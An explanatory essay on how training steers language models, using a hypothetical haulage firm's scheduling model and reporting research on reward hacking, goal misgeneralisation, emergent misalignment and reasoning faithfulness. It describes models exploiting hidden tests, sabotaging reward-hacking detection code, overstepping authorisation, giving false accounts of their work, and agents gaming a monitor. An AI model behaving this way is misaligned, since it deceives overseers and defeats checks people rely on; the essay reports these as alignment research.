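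The problem was fairly easy to fix. On eight tasks where both scores had been near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 chains of thought from a stronger model before RLVR. Causal importance after RLVR was then about 0.4 rather than the 0.05 reached without the examples, and sufficiency was about 65% rather than less than 10%. Adding either measure to the reward also worked, and it required no examples and didn't lower accuracy. The models were small and many of the tasks were short, so the results are only weak evidence of how often a large model's reasoning has no effect on its answer to a longer problem, such as planning a delivery schedule.

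Training choices can also make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring, although *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on instruction-following data made it more useful.

Another test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning and found that it affected their outputs. When asked to explain the changed outputs, the models failed to mention the inserted text in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints. Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer may therefore not reveal what influenced it.

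### The case for hidden states

Wang argues that researchers should treat hidden states as the main site of reasoning and the written text as a partial report of it. The paper compares this view with the view that reasoning happens in the text itself and the view that the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

Some of Wang's evidence is that hidden states can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant steps. Other evidence comes from interventions, such as the experiment that strengthened a few features. Meaningless filler text helps on some tasks, which supports the view that extra computation is what matters, but Wang points out that this doesn't explain why particular internal states have such specific effects.

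Chang and colleagues' results count against Wang's view. When they replaced a model's written reasoning with the reasoning from another problem, 95% of its answers changed. For a model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words, replacing the vectors changed only 2.5% of answers, and removing them changed 10.7%. Chang and colleagues still consider the vectors important, because replacing them moved the model towards the other problem's answer more often than replacing text did (48% compared with 30%). But the model usually gives the same answer without the vectors, so the evidence that it reasons in them is weak.

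This comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because reasoning borrowed from another problem contains the wrong numbers and perhaps the wrong answer, so it could mislead a model that would have succeeded with no text. Wang would change position if experiments that held computation equal repeatedly showed that editing the text had more influence than editing hidden states, or that extra computation alone produced the same gains. Few studies control for computation in this way.

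The two sides are also less opposed than the paper's title suggests. The model uses its hidden states to compute every token, whether or not it writes out its steps. It may have the answer to a short puzzle before it starts writing, but on a long chain of dependent steps, the text has to carry some results from one pass to the next. Wang accepts that text can be an essential part of the reasoning when a task forces the model to work through explicit steps.

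If the haulage firm can edit the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there, it can test whether the schedule depends on what the reasoning says. It could change the arrival time at the fourth stop from 10:40 to 11:40 and see whether the later times move and the model reorders any stops that no longer fit. As a control, it should also reword the same line without changing the time, which should change the schedule no more than the usual variation between runs. If the false arrival time doesn't affect the schedule on most days, the model isn't relying on that line, and instructions about how to write it won't make the deliveries more punctual.

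## Pointing the ability at the intended goal

Prompting, sampling and training all make some kind of output more likely, and the developer indicates which kind with a reward, a set of examples or an instruction. Each is only a proxy for the goal. The haulage firm wants punctual deliveries, rested drivers and customers who order again, but its training run uses only the verifier's results as feedback.

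### A checker with one rule missing

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A model can do this without intending to cheat. Suppose the firm starts training before adding the rule about drivers' breaks to its verifier, and the model makes 160 attempts with these hypothetical results.

| Schedule | Attempts | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the break | 128 | 20 | 15.6% |
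| Leaves out the break | 32 | 7 | 21.9% |

Only the 20 accepted schedules with a break are valid, which is the usual 12.5%. Schedules without a break pass more often because the vans have more time for deliveries. GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group, so schedules without a break get an average advantage of about +0.13, while those with a break get −0.03.

These small differences compound from round to round. Suppose for simplicity that in each new round the model leaves out the break as often as the previous round's accepted schedules did, and that the two acceptance rates never change. The odds of leaving out the break then grow by a factor of 1.4 per round.

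| Rounds of training | Leaves out the break | Verifier accepts | Really valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 16.9% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 26% | 17.2% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 57% | 19.2% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 21.1% | 1.9% |

Anyone watching only the verifier's figure would think the training was slowly working. In practice the model would also get better at the rest of the schedule, so the figure would rise faster and the problem would be even harder to notice.

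A dispatcher who read 20 accepted schedules before training would almost certainly find one that lacked a break. But if only 1% of accepted schedules used a different loophole, a sample of 20 would miss it 82% of the time, and training could still make it common. The dispatcher should therefore keep reading samples during training.

Advanced models find gaps like this in professional tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The table shows how the model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

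| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A model's score is poor evidence of its ability when the model pursues the score instead of the task. Counting these attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do, and discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

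### When several goals fit the same record

Even a reward that is always correct can still fail to determine which goal a system learns. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using small networks that played video games. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward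 throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate can hide this failure. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained network got the relocated coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline player. The trained network did not seek out the coin, and its small lead may have come from better dodging.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a network learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour a better guide than shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design or the training algorithm.

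More varied training can separate the intended goal from others that coincide with it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could find them anywhere. But a small amount of variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, the network kept heading for the corner until the cheese's positions in training covered a fairly large area.

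The haulage firm's records could contain a coincidence of the same kind. If the office always types the most urgent customer first, a model trained on those days might learn to serve whoever is first on the list. Shuffling the customers' order would separate the two goals with almost no effort.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them with GRPO. In one version, the correct answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. They then tested both sets of models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

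After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% of the questions correctly. After training on questions whose correct answer was always A, it chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about the score from always choosing A. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy, so the same reward led different models to learn different goals. In the first stage of training, models gave only a letter, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

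Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. Mishra and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its choice was wrong. They compared the last number in the reasoning with the answer, and separately used a language model as a judge.

| Model | Number check, varied position | Number check, always A | Judge, varied position | Judge, always A |
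|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |

The two checks disagree too much to give a reliable rate. The judge found this mismatch in 31% of Gemma's answers even after ordinary training, which suggests that it too often accepted weak reasoning as sound. But the rate rises steeply under both checks for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, so biased training changed how these models used the result rather than simply destroying their mathematical ability. A dispatcher who checks only the reasoning behind a schedule could therefore approve a bad schedule.

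The researchers then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with varied positions. Qwen2.5-3B's mismatch rate fell below 1% on both checks, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. A model can therefore appear to lose the bias on the training task but keep it on other tasks.

### Narrow training with wide effects

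Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on seemingly unrelated tasks. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) defines *emergent misalignment* as broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on a narrow domain. Researchers have produced it by fine-tuning on harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and examples of reward hacking.

Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers. In a control experiment, users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer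 security class, and the misalignment did not appear. The flawed code was the same, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent motive for writing it.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect without training on examples of bad answers. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when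 working as an agent with tools.

These results show that the effect can arise in realistic training, but not how often it does, because the researchers taught the model about the cheats and chose tasks where the cheats would work.

One explanation is that the model learned from its pre-training text that people who cheat or hide flaws tend to behave badly in other ways. Training that rewards one of these habits may then bring out the others. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified internal features associated with undesirable characters, including one that strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment, which suggests it is shallow, at least in models altered this way.

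A model can give a harmful answer even if its character hasn't changed. Mishra and colleagues gave their models a choice between a harmful option and honest work, and sampled each model 50 times. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Anyone who tested only the first arrangement might have concluded that training on mathematics had corrupted the model's values, when the model was still just choosing A.

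### Goals that no program can check

The haulage firm can use a program to check arrival times, but not to check whether a message about a late delivery is tactful. For goals that a program can't check, developers usually train with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. This method depends on human judgments, which are expensive and sometimes wrong.

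Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label the training data themselves. Their method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another, without contradictions. Its score for a set of labels is

U = α × Σ log P(label i | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. Suppose a model labels 100 messages as tactful or tactless. If the labels follow a concept the model recognises, it might give each one a 90% probability after seeing the others, and the sum would be −10.5. Random labels would get about 50% each, for a sum of −69.3. Calling every message tactful would also be very predictable, so the method adds simple logical rules, such as that two messages can't each be better than the other.

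The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, keeps any change that raises the score, and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it. Finally, the model is fine-tuned on the chosen labels.

The method worked as well as training on correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and the truth of common beliefs. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels for choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. Because the results seemed suspiciously good, the researchers removed the true labels from the data file and reran the method, and one of them separately replicated the findings with another model. They also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with the method. On average it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on conversation and safety but lower on mathematics and programming. However, these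 scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they measure agreement with another proxy.

The method failed on a preference the model had no basis for predicting. The researchers imagined someone who likes poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. Its accuracy was no better than chance, because the labels that fit together best according to the model had nothing to do with the sun. The method can bring out a widely shared concept such as truthfulness, but people have to specify their private goals themselves. For example, if the firm's dispatcher likes drivers to finish near home, the firm will have to tell the model.

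Another method uses reference answers instead of a verifier. In *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when that reasoning makes a given answer more probable. The reward depends on how one averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If nine of ten tokens have a probability of 99% and the tenth has 10%, reasoning that raises the tenth to 50% increases the ordinary average only from 0.90 to 0.94, but it increases the geometric mean from 0.79 to 0.92. With the ordinary average, useful reasoning may therefore add little reward, and training can collapse into empty reasoning. The method still needs a good answer to each question, so whoever writes the answers sets the goal.

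### What carries over between checkable and open-ended tasks

If training on checkable tasks also taught a model to give good open-ended answers, the firm could avoid some of these difficulties. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, tested this by varying the training questions and the source of the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time. The last two columns of the table show scores for open-ended conversation, as judged by another language model.

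| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

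Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems, where training with the verifier did slightly better. Conversation scores depended much more on the training method. Every method improved them, but they were highest when the reward model scored open-ended prompts. The verifier did not reward most of what makes a conversational answer good. Much of the reasoning ability was probably already in the base model, so several kinds of training could bring it out.

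The judge and the reward model may share biases, such as favoring longer answers. But models trained on conversation still scored higher than those trained on mathematics with a verifier (77.0% compared with 62.8%) when Arena-Hard's scoring discounted length and formatting, so those two factors don't explain the lead. The main experiments used models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models could behave differently.

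For the haulage firm, the verifier's verdicts may be enough to bring out scheduling ability, but they probably won't make the model's messages to customers as good as they could be. The firm would do better to include some customer messages in the training and have a reward model score them.

### Finishing the job without exceeding it

A model that acts on its own can reach the right result in ways the user never authorised. Suppose the firm lets its model book vehicles, and on a busy day neither van can reach the last customer in time. Hiring a subcontractor would satisfy every delivery constraint, but the firm might not want to pay for one. The model should stop and ask, but it gets no reward for asking if the reward counts only completed schedules.

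OpenAI encountered problems of this kind in 2026. According to OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, after changes that ranged from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and in September OpenAI cancelled its planned October release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, and that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving false accounts of what it had done.

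Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved at not giving up before a task was finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said balancing persistence and restraint was difficult, and that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

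A hypothetical grading scheme shows why it is hard to deter a model from overstepping without making it ask permission too often. A finished task earns 1 and a justified request for permission earns 0.5. The grader subtracts a penalty, c, when it flags the model for exceeding its authority, but it catches only 20% of real cases. Overstepping then earns 1 − 0.2c on average, so asking scores higher only if c is more than 2.5. If the grader also wrongly penalises 5% of authorised work, that work earns 1 − 0.05c on average, and the model scores higher by asking permission for everything once c exceeds 10. The penalty therefore has to be between 2.5 and 10.

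A grader that caught half of the real cases would widen the range to between 1 and 10. If the grader penalised authorised and unauthorised work equally often, no penalty would produce the right behaviour.

### Graders, prompts, specifications and rubrics

The firm can improve its grader by adding missing rules and testing it on deliberately bad schedules. This is the most direct remedy for a known loophole, and the easiest to verify. It doesn't help with loopholes nobody has thought of, which a stronger model is more likely to find because it will search more of the possibilities.

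Changing the training prompts can limit the damage when the verifier misses some cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in those tasks, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This fits the computer security class result, where a legitimate reason for the insecure code prevented the broad change. With this technique alone, the haulage firm's drivers would still get no breaks, so the firm should use it only in addition to a better verifier.

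METR believes that the wording of ordinary task instructions also influences how often models cheat, as do the prompts in the harness. An explicit ban on using hidden test files is easy to add, though a model may ignore it.

A written *specification* describes how a model should behave and which considerations take priority when they conflict. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to recall and reason about the text of safety policies before answering. They report that the models resisted harmful requests better and refused unnecessarily less often. A specification can distinguish between goals that the training data does not, such as serving the most urgent customer and serving the first one listed. It helps only if the model applies it, and reasoning models often fail to follow instructions.

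When a goal can't be checked automatically, *rubric rewards* break it into items that a judge model can score. A rubric for messages about late deliveries might ask for the new arrival time, an apology and a phone number. Wang and colleagues caution that rubrics are complicated to design and that the judge's ability limits the results. A rubric can also omit a requirement, as the verifier omitted drivers' breaks. If it doesn't mention honesty, a message that invents a reason for the delay can get full marks.

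### Ten failures that training reduced

The best evidence that developers can better direct a model toward the intended goal comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and *sycophancy*, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The models they trained had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

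Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and receive its scores on three to five safety tests without seeing the test questions. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

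A rise from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap. The agents' reward was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 40%. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting one test. The researchers also disqualified any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

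For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on another test the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, the methods chosen for further testing reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every case. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, which again shows the value of varied training signals.

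The agents could not use answers from a stronger model. In 74% of their methods, they built training data from the target model's own answers. The model must often have been able to produce the better behaviour already, so training could make it more frequent, as it did with reasoning.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had worked on. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods, while the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing a result.

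In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. After training on them, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, close to the released model's 72%. This is weaker evidence than the main experiments because Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit.

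A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a test's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study covers only known, measurable failures. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a common way for a model to pick up new habits.

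The haulage firm could copy the design on a small scale by training on the verifier's scores and a dispatcher's ratings, using days for which it has shuffled the order of the customers. It should also keep one measure out of training, such as how often drivers have to change the schedule on the road. If the verifier's score rises while drivers make more changes, the firm should stop training and read the schedules.
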